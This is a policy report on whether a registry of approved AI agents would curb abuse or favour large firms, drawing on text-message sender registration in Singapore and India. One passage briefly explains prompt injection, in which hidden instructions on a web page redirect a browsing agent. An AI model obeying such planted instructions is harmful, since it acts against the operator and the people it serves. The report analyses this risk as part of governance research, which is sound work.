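# Would a Registry of Approved AI Agents Reduce Abuse or Protect Large Companies? Evidence from Text-Message Sender Registration

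## What registering an AI agent means, and why text messaging is the comparison

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, for a person or organisation. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers the person typing to it, an agent deals with outsiders. For example, it might open an airline's website, fill in the form and pay for a seat. The person or company that runs an agent and is responsible for it is its operator, and the airline often cannot tell who that is.

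Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from people and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) open their proposal for agent IDs with those figures. Most agents do little to identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that the other party was dealing with an AI. Seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that websites could check it against. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could confirm where they came from.

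A registry is a list of identified parties that others consult before letting them act. Under the proposals for AI agents, an operator would have to identify itself, and perhaps pass some checks, before its agent could act on other people's websites, payment systems and networks. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the United States had no federal law on AI identity and no technical standard covered the whole chain from the person who gives an instruction to the last agent that handles it. Businesses that send text messages already face similar rules in several countries. Singapore requires registration of the names shown on texts, and India requires registration of every sender and every message template. In the United States, a business that wants to text its customers is checked and scored, and pays several charges.

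### What an agent's identity could be for

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the purposes of registration. They argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. The equivalents they propose for agents sit outside the agents' own software.

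Identity binding is meant to let people reach someone responsible for an agent. It first establishes the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or to particular actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, as internet providers can when the police investigate a subscriber.

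Certification links an agent to claims that others can verify and the issuer can revoke. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how far it may act without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after use. The third tool is an agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. The operator's identity and any certificates can be attached to this ID. An investigator can use it to attribute actions on several websites to the same agent, or to connect a helper program with the agent that launched it.

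Certification is by far the hardest of these to do honestly. An identity check can rely on the kind of documents banks already collect, but a certificate needs evidence about how software behaves, and Chan and colleagues concede that meaningful guarantees may be impossible. They also cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Certificates are most useful to those who could not earn trust any other way, which is a problem for any list that grants them without careful checks.

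### Four choices in any registry

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. Her model is the company register, which lets anyone suing a company look up the name and address it had to file and serve papers there without first tracing its shareholders. The designers of a similar register for AI agents must choose whom to list, what to check, who decides, and how to treat those not listed.

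A registry could list operators, agent products, single running copies, or the names under which messages are sent, and the choice depends largely on the registry's purpose. In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean the link between an action and a human who can answer for it, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A list of operators would be enough for that purpose. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with its own goals, so that a court could penalize the agent as well as its owner. They doubt that any count of programs could achieve this, and propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run.

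Registries differ in what they check. The lightest verifies nothing and only issues a number. The lowest tier in Werbach's *Agents, Inc* does only this, while a higher tier carries legal protections meant to attract operators. A stricter registry confirms that the operator exists, or that it has a right to the name it uses. The strictest kind examines conduct, or the wording of messages. Pre-vetting means checking applicants before listing them, rather than acting on complaints afterwards. It takes time and money from every applicant, including the honest ones, but a registry that waits for complaints can act only after someone has been hurt.

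Who decides is partly a legal question. Hadfield wants a public registry because a private scheme can only settle matters between its members and the parties to a transaction, and agents will also harm third parties. The more modest proposal she published with Hendrycks and Wu six months later would start with private registries and existing technical standards, and would need no new law or agency. A registry would give each agent a pseudonymous identifier that reveals nothing to strangers but that the registry can trace to a person or company on request.

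Whoever keeps the list has power over those who need to be on it. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID system could fail to recognise a competing system's IDs, which would benefit a dominant firm. Similarly, a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. In this report, entrenchment means an advantage that a rule gives to established firms over small or new ones.

Proposals differ in how they treat unlisted agents. Under Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's scheme, a merchant may ignore identity altogether, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for more, depending on the risk of the transaction. A network could also put a warning label on unlisted parties or block them. Hadfield's own paper describes a stricter version, in which anyone dealing with an agent has a legal duty to verify its registration. Revoking the registration would then work as an "off-switch", because the agent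 would lose its customers at once.

Arbel and colleagues also want a legal mandate eventually, because they think voluntary checking would miss the cases that matter most. A pedestrian struck by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. An agent built to deceive will present false credentials, a buyer of illegal goods would rather not see any, and some ordinary businesses find it convenient not to check. This seems right about fraud, but it also means that the registry that reduces abuse most is the one that most harms an honest operator who cannot get listed.

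### How a business text reaches a phone

A business text usually starts in software, such as a clinic's booking system or a shop's customer database. The software sends it to a messaging provider, also called an aggregator, which passes businesses' texts to the phone networks. ACMA's *Telecommunications (SMS Sender ID Register) Industry Standard 2025* (2025), from Australia's telecoms regulator, sets out the roles of companies along the route. The originating provider deals directly with the business and agrees to send its messages. A transiting provider may carry them between networks. The terminating provider delivers them to customers on its own mobile network.

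Phone companies and apps can stop a text message at several points on its way to the recipient. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes the firewall that the recipient's phone company typically runs, which inspects routing data and looks for suspicious volumes and near-identical messages. Phone companies increasingly analyse the wording too. If the text gets through, a message centre stores it until the phone connects to the network (*Mitigating Smishing*, 2024). An app on the phone may still classify it as spam.

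These filters cannot identify who wrote a message. Only the originating provider has dealt with the business; companies further along receive a text with a name on it. That name, the sender ID, appears in place of a phone number at the top of a business text. *Investigating Threats Posed by SMS Origin Spoofing to IoT Devices* (2023) reports that a customer of a commercial text gateway can set it to any string. Unless somebody checks, a fraudster can therefore send a text under a bank's name.

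Phones group all messages with the same sender ID into one thread, as ACMA's *Introduction (User guide for telcos)* explains. This makes the forgery more convincing, because a fake delivery notice from "AusPost" appears directly beneath the real ones from Australia Post. The example comes from *Prepare now for the SMS sender ID Register*, the marketing association ADMA's advice to its members.

A register lets every company that carries a text message check the sender's name against a list. In Australia, phone companies look up each name and relabel unregistered ones "Unverified", according to ACMA's *How the SMS Sender ID Register works* (2026). The lookup does not detect a compromised sender, which is a registered sender whose account or identity someone else is using, because its name is on the list.

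### Where the comparison holds

Text messages and AI agents both let people contact strangers cheaply and automatically, and the stranger sees a name that the sender chose. Software that requests a web page sends a short line of text naming the program, and its author can write anything there. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray tested how websites respond to these names (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They requested pages from about 4,700 of the most visited websites, once as a Chrome browser and once as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetching software gives, and kept everything else the same. About 21% of the sites that served the browser refused the supposed agent. Only 5.7% refused an invented research bot that named no company.

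They then used Anthropic's real fetching tool, which sends its requests from addresses the company has published, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to send to their imitation of it. The real tool received 77% of them. So most of these sites accepted the agent and refused only an unproved claim to be it. Sender IDs in text messaging have the same problem, and here the published addresses serve as the register.

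Agent registration resembles text-message registration in other ways. Cloudflare and Akamai sit between visitors and 49% of the sites in the study and account for 75% of the refusals, so a few companies could enforce a list, as phone networks can. The burden of proving an agent's identity also falls unevenly. Chen and colleagues write that declaring an agent's name is a small burden for a company with its own address range and a large one for everyone else, including people who build agents from open-source tools. They propose signed requests, which any operator could use.

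### Where it may fail

One operator can appear as many independent agents because an agent's abilities are easy to copy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes this problem as unsolved. Tests that a human is unique, such as biometric scans, do not work for agents. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent may launch a swarm of copies for a single task and delete them afterwards, leaving nothing to investigate. A text-message sender ID belongs to an organisation, which is much harder to duplicate. Registering operators instead of individual agents would avoid most of these problems, but the registry would contain no information about what any particular agent is like.

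Agents also change after approval. A registry can fix the wording of a text message in advance, as India's does, but an agent decides what to do as it runs. Its model, instructions and memory may all be replaced over time, and Arbel and colleagues ask at what point it stops being the agent that was approved. Chan and colleagues say that certificates may become more out of date the longer an agent runs, and that vetting the developer achieves little if many users modify the software themselves.

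Unlike a text message, an agent can also be manipulated by whoever is on the receiving end. It reads the pages it visits, and hostile instructions hidden in a page can redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they covered. An honest operator's registered agent could therefore act like a compromised sender even if nobody had stolen a password.

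The difference that most weakens the comparison is that a text has to cross a phone company's network, while an agent can pass for a person using a browser. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals software received under an AI name disappeared when the same software was identified as Chrome. *FP-Agent* (2026) calls voluntary identification schemes ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. A registry that burdens declared agents and cannot detect undeclared ones gives operators a reason to stop declaring their agents.

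### Two calculations

Displacement is abuse that moves to an ungated channel when somebody gates another one. It separates channel abuse, the fraud that arrives through the gated channel, from total abuse, the fraud through all channels together:

net fall in total abuse = abuse stopped on the channel × (1 − share displaced)

In an invented example, a register stops 700 of the 1,000 fraudulent texts that used to arrive each month, but 60% of those reappear as phone calls or messages in chat apps. The regulator correctly reports a 70% fall in fraudulent texts, but total abuse falls by only 700 × (1 − 0.6), or 280. The other 420 attempts may be counted in other statistics or not at all. With 30% displaced, the net fall would be 490, and with 90% it would be 70. The formula treats all attempts as equal, so it understates the benefit if fraud by phone call succeeds less often than fraud by text,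 and overstates it if phone fraud succeeds more often. For AI agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu give the example that strict limits on ordinary payment systems could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where there is less oversight.

The other calculation divides a fixed fee by volume. Suppose registration costs 100 dollars and each text costs one cent (both figures are invented). For a clinic that sends 1,000 texts, the fee adds 10 cents to each, making them eleven times as expensive. For a retailer that sends a million, it adds a hundredth of a cent, or 1%. A fraudster who sends a million texts before anyone closes the account also pays only 1% more per text, while one who loses the account after 1,000 pays eleven times as much. The fee therefore deters fraud mainly where somebody removes bad senders quickly.

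For agents, the answer also depends on whether the registry lists operators or individual copies. A fee of 100 dollars per operator is negligible for a company that runs 10,000 short-lived copies, but the same fee per copy would total a million dollars. A hobbyist with one agent would pay 100 dollars either way.

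## Singapore: mandatory registration of the names shown on texts

Singapore's registry checks an applicant's identity and whether the applicant has some claim to the sender name, but not the wording of the messages.

Singapore piloted the registration of sender IDs, the names shown on texts, in 2021. That December and the following January, fraudsters sent texts that appeared in the same thread as genuine messages from OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million (a Singapore dollar was worth about 78 US cents in mid-2026). In March 2022 a voluntary scheme opened in which any organisation worried about impersonation could list its sender IDs. The operator is the Singapore Network Information Centre (SGNIC), a company owned by the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to SGNIC's *Overview of SMS Sender ID Registry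 ("SSIR")*.

Only 198 merchants had joined the registry by October 2022, while registration was still voluntary, according to IMDA, the regulator. That month, IMDA's *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022) announced that everyone who sends texts under a name would have to register from 31 January 2023. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) records more than 1,200 organisations and 2,600 names in the registry days before the deadline. By December 2023 close to 4,000 merchants had registered, about twenty times the number at the announcement. A clinic whose name nobody forges gained nothing from joining until unregistered names became suspicious, so most of the newcomers were probably paying to prevent the forgery of other organisations' names. The count also leaves out any businesses that stopped texting instead of registering.

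### Applying for a name

An applicant first needs a Unique Entity Number, which Singapore issues to companies, charities and societies. To get one, a foreign firm must set up a local subsidiary or register a branch with the company regulator, and IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* adds that it must then meet the disclosure rules of the Companies Act. The firm's offices abroad can text under the registered name once the Singapore entity has signed a letter authorising them. Dotdigital, in *Send SMS in Singapore*, tells its marketing-software customers that a business with no presence in Singapore cannot text people there.

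The applicant then opens an account on the registry's website. It gives its registered name and address, appoints an administrator, proves its identity through Corppass (the state's login system for organisations) and lists the messaging providers it uses. SGNIC reviews the account and, if it approves, asks for the set-up fee within 30 days.

Only then can the organisation apply for names, which SGNIC allots first come, first served. SGNIC's *Sender ID Rules of Registration* require names of 3 to 11 characters and bar non-Latin scripts and generic names such as "OTP". If the name has no obvious link to the company, SGNIC may ask for evidence, such as a website or a brochure. Names are case-sensitive, so a business that uses both "PineApple" and "PineAPPLE" must register both. After a second payment, SGNIC sends the approved name to the messaging providers in a weekly update. The whole process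 takes about 19 days if the documents are in order and the applicant pays promptly.

After registering a name, a business must also pass the checks of its text-message provider, and only providers licensed by IMDA may carry registered names. SGNIC reports that some businesses registered successfully but never sent their provider the documents it required, so the provider refused their texts or marked them as suspect. If a business misses a renewal, SGNIC removes the name on the day it expires, and the business has to apply again, behind anyone who has already applied for it.

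Providers check that a text under a registered name comes from the name owner's account or from an authorised representative. This check does not catch texts sent by scammers who have taken over a poorly secured account, which SGNIC acknowledges has happened. SGNIC recommends two-factor login, regular changes of access keys and a daily cap on messages, but a business can ignore all of these and stay on the list.

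### Labelled or blocked?

Accounts differ on what happens to a text sent under an unregistered name. *How to register your sender ID for SMS messaging in Singapore*, a help page from the business phone company CloudTalk, says local providers block it. SGNIC says it arrives under the heading "Likely-SCAM".

Singapore labels unregistered sender names rather than blocking them. The confusion on this point dates from 2022, when IMDA announced that it would label them for around six months, to give slower businesses time to register, and then block them all. That period ended in mid-2023, but the labelling continued. IMDA's summary with figures for December 2023 and SGNIC's current guidance both give labelling as the rule.

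Blocking happens in narrower cases. Phone networks and providers block texts that use a registered name but arrive through a provider outside the scheme. Under SGNIC's *User Agreement*, they are also meant to block names on a separate blacklist. A provider may also refuse an unregistered customer, which looks like blocking to that customer, so CloudTalk's account may well be accurate about its users' experience.

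The label puts every unregistered sender under one heading, which IMDA compared to a spam folder. An overseas hotel's booking confirmation can appear beside a fake bank alert, and the recipient cannot tell from the heading which is genuine. Australia later adopted a milder form of the label.

### What a small sender pays

SGNIC charges S$500 once for each organisation and S$200 a year for each name, before tax. With tax the figures are S$545 and S$218. For one name, before tax, the fee per text works out as follows:

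| Texts sent in a year | Fee per text, first year | Fee per text, later years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 cents | 20 cents |
| 10,000 | 7 cents | 2 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 cents | 0.02 cents |

Gagnon's *SMS messaging additional compliance considerations for Singapore* lists a price of $0.04211 per text sent through Waitwhile, which makes queue-management software. That is about 5.4 Singapore cents if the price is in US dollars. At that price, a clinic sending 1,000 reminders a year would pay about fourteen times as much per text in its first year as it would without the registry, and nearly five times as much in later years. A retailer sending a million would pay 1.3% more in the first year and 0.4% more in later years. The annual fee alone exceeds the price of the texts for anyone sending fewer than about 3,700 a year.

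Even for public agencies, a one-off campaign may not justify the cost of registering a name, according to Postman's *More about Sender ID registration*, a guide for agencies that use the government's bulk-messaging service. The guide advises them to check whether they can reuse a name they have already registered. A private firm with a single name has no other name to reuse, and the rules forbid organisations to share names.

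Foreign firms bear the heaviest burden. An online shop abroad with a few dozen customers in Singapore would have to maintain a company or branch there to text them under its own name, and the legal and filing costs of doing so would almost certainly exceed the registry's fees.

The fee does little to deter fraudsters. Phishing (tricking people into revealing bank or card details) cost the average victim S$6,384 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. One successful scam of that size would cover the first-year charges nine times over. If registration deters fraudsters, it must be because they need a real Singapore organisation to apply, and that organisation can be traced.

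### Did registration reduce SMS scams?

IMDA reports that SMS scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, after the voluntary scheme opened, and then fell 70% in the three months after registration became mandatory.

The 64% fall is measured from a peak. IMDA put SMS's share of all scam reports at about 10% in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022, and applying these shares to police totals gives rough counts. Police recorded 23,933 scams in 2021, so about 2,400 came by SMS. They recorded 13,576 in the first half of 2022, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scams And Cybercrime Statistics 2023* (2023). If half of those fell in the second quarter, about 540 came by SMS that quarter. A 64% fall to 540 implies about 1,500 in the last quarter of 2021, which leaves only about 900 for the first nine months of that year, or 300 a quarter.

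On these numbers, SMS scams ran at five times their usual level in late 2021, and after the celebrated fall they were still well above their earlier level. The inputs are rounded and the quarterly split is a guess, so the second finding could change, but the peak would remain under any reasonable rounding. The OCBC wave explains part of the peak. If half of the bank's 790 victims were caught before the end of December, that campaign made up about a quarter of the SMS scams in the last three months of 2021. Scams of all kinds also fell 16% between the second half of 2021 and the first half of 2022.

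The voluntary registry had fewer than 200 members by then. It may still have helped, since scammers had the most to gain from faking the names of a handful of banks. But banks had also agreed in January 2022 to stop putting clickable links in texts to customers, and a wave of this kind tends to subside anyway. The registry probably accounts for only a small part of the 64%.

The 70% drop is harder to judge because IMDA gives neither the case counts nor the period it used for comparison. The three main networks, Singtel, StarHub and M1, were also due to start filtering texts from any sender for malicious links from the end of October 2022. If IMDA compared February to April 2023 with the previous three months, the filters were running in both periods, and registration explains most of the further drop. If it compared them with a year earlier, both measures contributed. Either way, three months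 is a short test, and SMS was still among the five most common ways for scammers to reach victims in the first half of 2023.

The table gives a longer run of figures from the 2025 brief and the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*, *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The SMS entries for 2021 and 2022 are based on IMDA's shares. Dashes mark missing figures.

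| Period | All scams | By SMS | SMS share | By messaging apps | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | about 2,400 | 10% | – | 632.0 |
| 2022 | 31,728 | – | 8% (April–June) | – | 660.7 |
| 2023 | 46,563 | – | – | 12,368 | 651.8 |
| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,285 | 2.5% | 15,145 | 1,112.4 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 450 | 1.2% | 9,355 | 913.1 |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | 252 | 1.3% | 4,731 | 500.2 |
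| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | – | – | 4,636 | 410.6 |

SMS scams fell by nearly half between 2021 and 2024, while scams overall more than doubled. If SMS scams had grown at the same rate as scams overall, there would have been about 5,100 in 2024 instead of 1,285. Registration and the filters are the obvious candidates for what made SMS much less useful to scammers.

SMS scams fell a further 65% in 2025. Filtering and policing seem more likely causes than the registration rule, which had not changed since January 2023. Phone companies blocked around 40 million suspected scam texts that year, and police disrupted about 80% more scam-linked phone lines than in 2024. By the summer of 2026, over 270,000 subscribers had switched on an option to refuse all texts from abroad. The registry was nearly two years old in 2024 but had not prevented that year's 1,285 cases. Many probably came from ordinary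 mobile numbers, because the registry covers business senders and does not accept the numbers of SIM cards.

The registered name with the best result is the government's own, "gov.sg". Government agencies now send nearly all their texts under this sender ID. They had sent 360 million texts under that name by mid-2026, and the police report no scam texts from it.

### Where the scams went

In 2023, police thought scams were moving from SMS to apps such as WhatsApp, so they launched a WhatsApp service for checking suspicious messages. Cases that began on messaging apps rose from about 3,200 (23.6% of all cases) in the first half of 2022 to about 6,600 (29.4%) a year later.

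There were too few SMS scams to explain the increase. Singapore had 540 SMS cases a quarter, so even if all of them had moved to an app, they would have supplied only about 1,100 of the 3,400 extra cases. Most WhatsApp cases were also a different type of fraud. Job scams, in which a fake employer pays small commissions for online tasks and then asks for deposits, made up 60.2% of them. Phishing, the crime in the OCBC texts, made up 12.8%, or about 590 cases. Scams also grew on social media and by phone over the same period.

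General growth therefore accounts for most of the rise to 51,501. The share of SMS fraud that was displaced, which the earlier formula requires, cannot be estimated from police data. Around a thousand SMS cases a year were stopped while tens of thousands of cases occurred elsewhere, so the annual totals would look much the same whether all of the stopped cases moved to other channels or none did. The data do show the most a registry could have achieved in 2021. SMS carried a tenth of all scams that year, so a perfect registry with no displacement would have cut the total by a tenth.

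SMS and messaging-app scam cases both fell in 2025, which is evidence against the idea that fraud was still moving from one to the other. But reported scams by people posing as government officials more than doubled, from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, and losses reached S$242.9 million, even though nobody was faking "gov.sg" by text. Most began with a phone call, typically from a supposed bank or insurance employee who passed the victim on to a supposed investigator. These scams rely on long conversations that would not have fit in a text message, so they were not displaced SMS scams. They do show that securing an institution's name on one channel gave it little protection from impersonation on others. Official-impersonation cases fell from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026.

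Apple's iMessage is the clearest example of a way round the registry. An iMessage appears in the same iPhone app as an ordinary text, but it travels over the internet, and the sender ID rules do not apply to it. The 2026 police brief describes a continuing run of fake courier notices sent by iMessage from overseas numbers or from email addresses made of random characters. They claim that a parcel has a faulty address and lead to a copy of the courier's website, where victims enter their card details to pay a small redelivery fee. Sender registration was designed to stop this kind of fraud.

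In late 2025 the government ordered Apple and Google to deal with accounts on their messaging services that posed as government agencies. The registry had protected the name "gov.sg" only on SMS, and the order extended that protection to internet messages. An AI agent can similarly get around a list of approved agents by passing for a person in a browser, but in that case there is no single company for the government to order to act.

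### SIM cards, mules and shell companies

Singapore also requires SIM card buyers to register, and scammers have mostly met this requirement with other people's identities. They use the SIM cards to send texts from ordinary numbers, open WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, and receive money through PayNow, the local instant-payment service.

The 2024 police brief describes several ways criminals get SIM cards. People known as mules sell or give away cards registered in their own names, or let others sign up with their details. Some shop assistants registered extra cards to customers without their knowledge. Runners bought prepaid cards in Singapore's convenience stores and carried them to a syndicate in Malaysia. Police seized more than 31,000 cards that year. Since January 2025, handing over a SIM card for criminal use has been punishable by a fine of up to S$10,000, up to three years in prison,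 or both.

Scammers continued to use mobile lines. Police disrupted more than 9,200 scam-linked lines in 2023, 57,700 in 2024 and 105,000 in 2025. Part of that increase reflects greater police effort, so the figures are a poor measure of how many lines scammers had. But according to the 2025 brief, scammers were still getting SIM cards through mules and shell companies after IMDA and the phone companies had tightened registration. Checks also varied between sellers. One company, SIMBA, accounted for more than 39,300 of the lines disrupted in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the lines disrupted at StarHub belonged to its sub-brand, eight.

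The authorities have responded by limiting what each identity can be used for. Since 28 February 2026, one person can register at most ten postpaid SIM cards across all networks. A separate scheme restricts known mules, both people and firms, from taking out another line and, since July, from registering a new company with their state login. By the end of June it covered 1,439 SIM mules and 53 companies.

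The sender registry's identity check would not necessarily stop a shell company, because a legally registered company with no real business can still have the entity number and Corppass login that SGNIC accepts as proof of identity. The police briefs describe shells obtaining SIM cards but give no case of one registering a sender ID. SGNIC could still stop a shell from taking a well-known bank's name, because it can ask for proof of a link to the bank.

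### Duties on the platforms

From June 2024 Singapore took a different approach by putting obligations on the companies that run the channels. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, codes of practice require certain services to detect and remove scam accounts quickly, take reasonable steps against fake accounts, and report each year on their actions. The first code covered Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, Telegram and WeChat. A second covered Carousell, a local marketplace, and Facebook's marketplace, pages and advertisements. The second code also requires services to offer a payment option that holds the buyer's money until delivery, and to check sellers against government records, which is itself a form of registration.

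Scams involving the platforms under these duties fell by 36.5% in 2025, against 27.6% for all scams. The timing is consistent with the codes having helped. Cases rose to 26,563 in the first half of 2024, slipped to about 24,900 in the second half, just after the codes took effect, and dropped to under 20,000 in the first half of 2025. TikTok, which the 2024 codes did not cover, had 37.8% more cases in 2025. Police conclude that the codes have been effective.

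Other factors explain some of the fall. Concert tickets were the most common item in online shopping scams in 2024, and these scams fell by 42.5% the next year, partly because there was less ticket fraud. Cases on Telegram almost doubled in 2024 and then fell by 44.7%, which left them about 8% above their 2023 level. Shopee had the steepest decline of any shopping platform, at 60.4%. It had no duties under the codes, although its staff had begun working in the police's anti-scam unit. Arrests also contributed, and police attribute the fall in "fake friend" calls in 2024 to raids on three gangs in Malaysia.

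Still, scammers reached 84.1% of victims through online services in 2025, so even a modest improvement there would spare more people than any further gain on SMS could. Cutting messaging-app scams by a tenth that year would have spared 935 victims, twice the total number of SMS scam victims. The duties on platforms also cost nothing to a clinic that sends reminders, because only a few very large companies have to comply.

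The advantage had disappeared by the first half of 2026, when all scams fell by 14.4% from a year earlier and those on designated platforms by 14.1%. Messaging-app cases fell by only 2.0%, to 4,636, and Carousell cases rose by 17.1%, to 1,555. Many of the Carousell cases involved sellers who took deposits for Pokémon cards and never delivered them. Phone-call cases, which the codes did not cover, fell by 49.1%, the largest drop among the main channels.

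Police disrupted 19% fewer mobile lines than in the first half of 2025, but 13% more WhatsApp accounts and 72% more websites. They interpret this as a sign that scammers are moving from phone lines to online platforms. New codes issued on 17 August 2026 extend coverage to iMessage, FaceTime, Google's messaging app and Google Meet, and require platforms to check that anyone advertising financial services holds a licence. The government has also proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for companies that do not comply.

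## India: registering every sender and every message template

A business in India must register itself, each sender ID it uses (known locally as a header) and a template for each kind of message. A template is the fixed wording of a message, with gaps for details that change, such as a name or an amount. Phone companies compare each business text with the sender's registered templates and reject it if it does not match. No other country in this comparison requires as much. Singapore's registry does not cover the wording of messages, and reviewers in the United States see only sample messages.

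These duties come from the *Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations, 2018*, issued by the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). The rules took full effect in February 2019, but phone companies began checking sender IDs on 1 September 2020 and templates on 8 March 2021.

### Why India replaced its first register

India had registered telemarketers before. *Telechain* (Singanamalla, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) describes both the old system and the new one. The researchers, who included staff from TRAI and the messaging company Tanla, helped design the new system, so they were evaluating their own work.

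Under the old rules, a telemarketer paid 10,000 rupees (about 133 US dollars) to register and then received a list of the roughly 230 million phone numbers whose owners had refused advertising. It was supposed to remove those numbers from its campaigns. Some firms instead used the list as a cheap source of working numbers and sent adverts to them from ordinary SIM cards, at about an eighth of the business rate.

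The new system stores each of those numbers as a hash, a scrambled code that software can compare with other codes but cannot easily turn back into a number. Singanamalla and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still hash every possible Indian mobile number and look for matches, and they recommend adding a secret key.

Seven phone companies hold the records on a shared ledger, a database that each company keeps a copy of. Several of them must approve each new entry. The companies are competitors and had been reluctant to share customer data. With the ledger, when a customer refuses adverts, the refusal takes effect everywhere within about an hour, instead of a week or more. The ledger cannot show whether an applicant is honest, so staff at a phone company still check the documents by hand.

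Phone companies also look for names that resemble someone else's. In an example from Singanamalla and colleagues, the State Bank of India might text as "STABAN", while a company called SBI Banquets could ask for "SBIBAN" and pass for the bank. Phone companies rejected 23,890 such look-alikes during registration.

### One bank alert through the check

A bank that wants to text customers whenever money leaves their accounts first proves its identity to a phone company. It then obtains a sender ID, registers a template such as "Rs [amount] debited from account ending [digits]", and names the telemarketers that may send texts for it. In India, "telemarketer" covers messaging providers, even those that carry no advertising.

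When a customer pays for something, the bank's software sends the alert to a telemarketer with three codes, which identify the bank, the sender ID and the template. The telemarketer puts the message through a check known as scrubbing, either on its own server or through another company's service. The scrubbing software checks whether the telemarketer may use that sender ID, whether the template is registered to that sender ID, and whether the message matches the template everywhere except in the gaps. If everything matches, the software issues a token, which the phone company verifies before delivering the text.

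The software checks customers' preferences before sending a loan offer from the bank, but not before sending this alert, because an alert is not advertising. Customers can refuse all promotional texts or only some of seven categories, one of which is banking and insurance. The software removes anyone who has refused such offers, unless that person has consented to hear from that bank. Customers who register no preference receive every category, and more than 1.12 billion subscribers had registered none by the middle of 2026, according to ANI's *TRAI Acts Against 1.83 Lakh Resources for Spam Control* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000).

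Scrubbing is strict about form. The software rejects a genuine alert in exactly the registered words if the bank leaves out the template's code.

### The failure of 8 March 2021

Phone companies switched on template checking, known as scrubbing, on Monday, 8 March 2021. Singanamalla and colleagues report that only 49.2% of messages arrived after scrubbing. The missing messages included bank alerts, login codes, payment confirmations and messages about registering for COVID-19 vaccination. Free Press Journal's *Amid disruptions TRAI suspends new norms for commercial text messages* also lists railway bookings. Press estimates of the disruption at the time were a little lower. Udayavani's *Amid disruptions, TRAI suspends new norms for commercial text messages* put failures and delays at 40%.

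In 54% of the failures, the business had not registered a template, and in 41%, the sender had used the template code incorrectly. Only 5% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all messages, involved wording that differed from the registered text, and most of those were probably careless edits.

The next day, TRAI's *temporary suspension of implementation of Content template Scrubbing functionality* (2021) stopped the check for seven days. On 17 March the phone companies turned it back on, but let failing messages through and recorded why they failed. TRAI then tried to embarrass the defaulters. Its *Press release on implementation of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations* (2021), dated 26 March, named 40 businesses and 40 telemarketers. The businesses included the State Bank of India, HDFC Bank, ICICI Bank, the National Stock Exchange, Flipkart and Samsung's Indian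 subsidiary. Some banks had registered their templates but were not sending the codes. The telemarketers included Tanla, whose staff helped to write the Telechain study.

Rejections began in earnest on 1 April, according to TRAI's announcement that day, or on 2 April, according to Singanamalla and colleagues. The delivery rate fell to 90% and was back above 95% within a week.

The procedure was probably partly at fault, because so many of the country's largest companies got it wrong on the same day. TRAI blamed businesses for a lack of care, and they had had two years' notice. But phone companies could have run the check without rejecting any messages from the start, as they did from 17 March. The lists of failures would have shown them the problem before customers lost any messages. TRAI suspended the check within a day because large banks were failing it, and it probably would not have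 moved as fast for a few thousand small shops.

### What it cost small firms

Singanamalla and colleagues give the 10,000-rupee fee for telemarketers but not the charge to a business that registers its own name. At the bulk price they quote, 0.085 rupees a text, that fee would buy about 118,000 messages. A small agency might need months to send that many, but a firm that sends a million texts a day would hardly notice the fee.

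Scrubbing was a bigger burden than the fee. Small telemarketers could previously download the list of people who had refused adverts and remove those people themselves. Hashing ended that, and Singanamalla and colleagues accept that some small firms could not afford their own server. Those firms could pay a small charge to a scrubbing service, but larger telemarketers run some of these services. A small firm may therefore have to pay a competitor and give it the phone numbers of its clients' customers. This is a clear case of entrenchment, because the rule let large telemarketers earn money from work that small firms used to do themselves.

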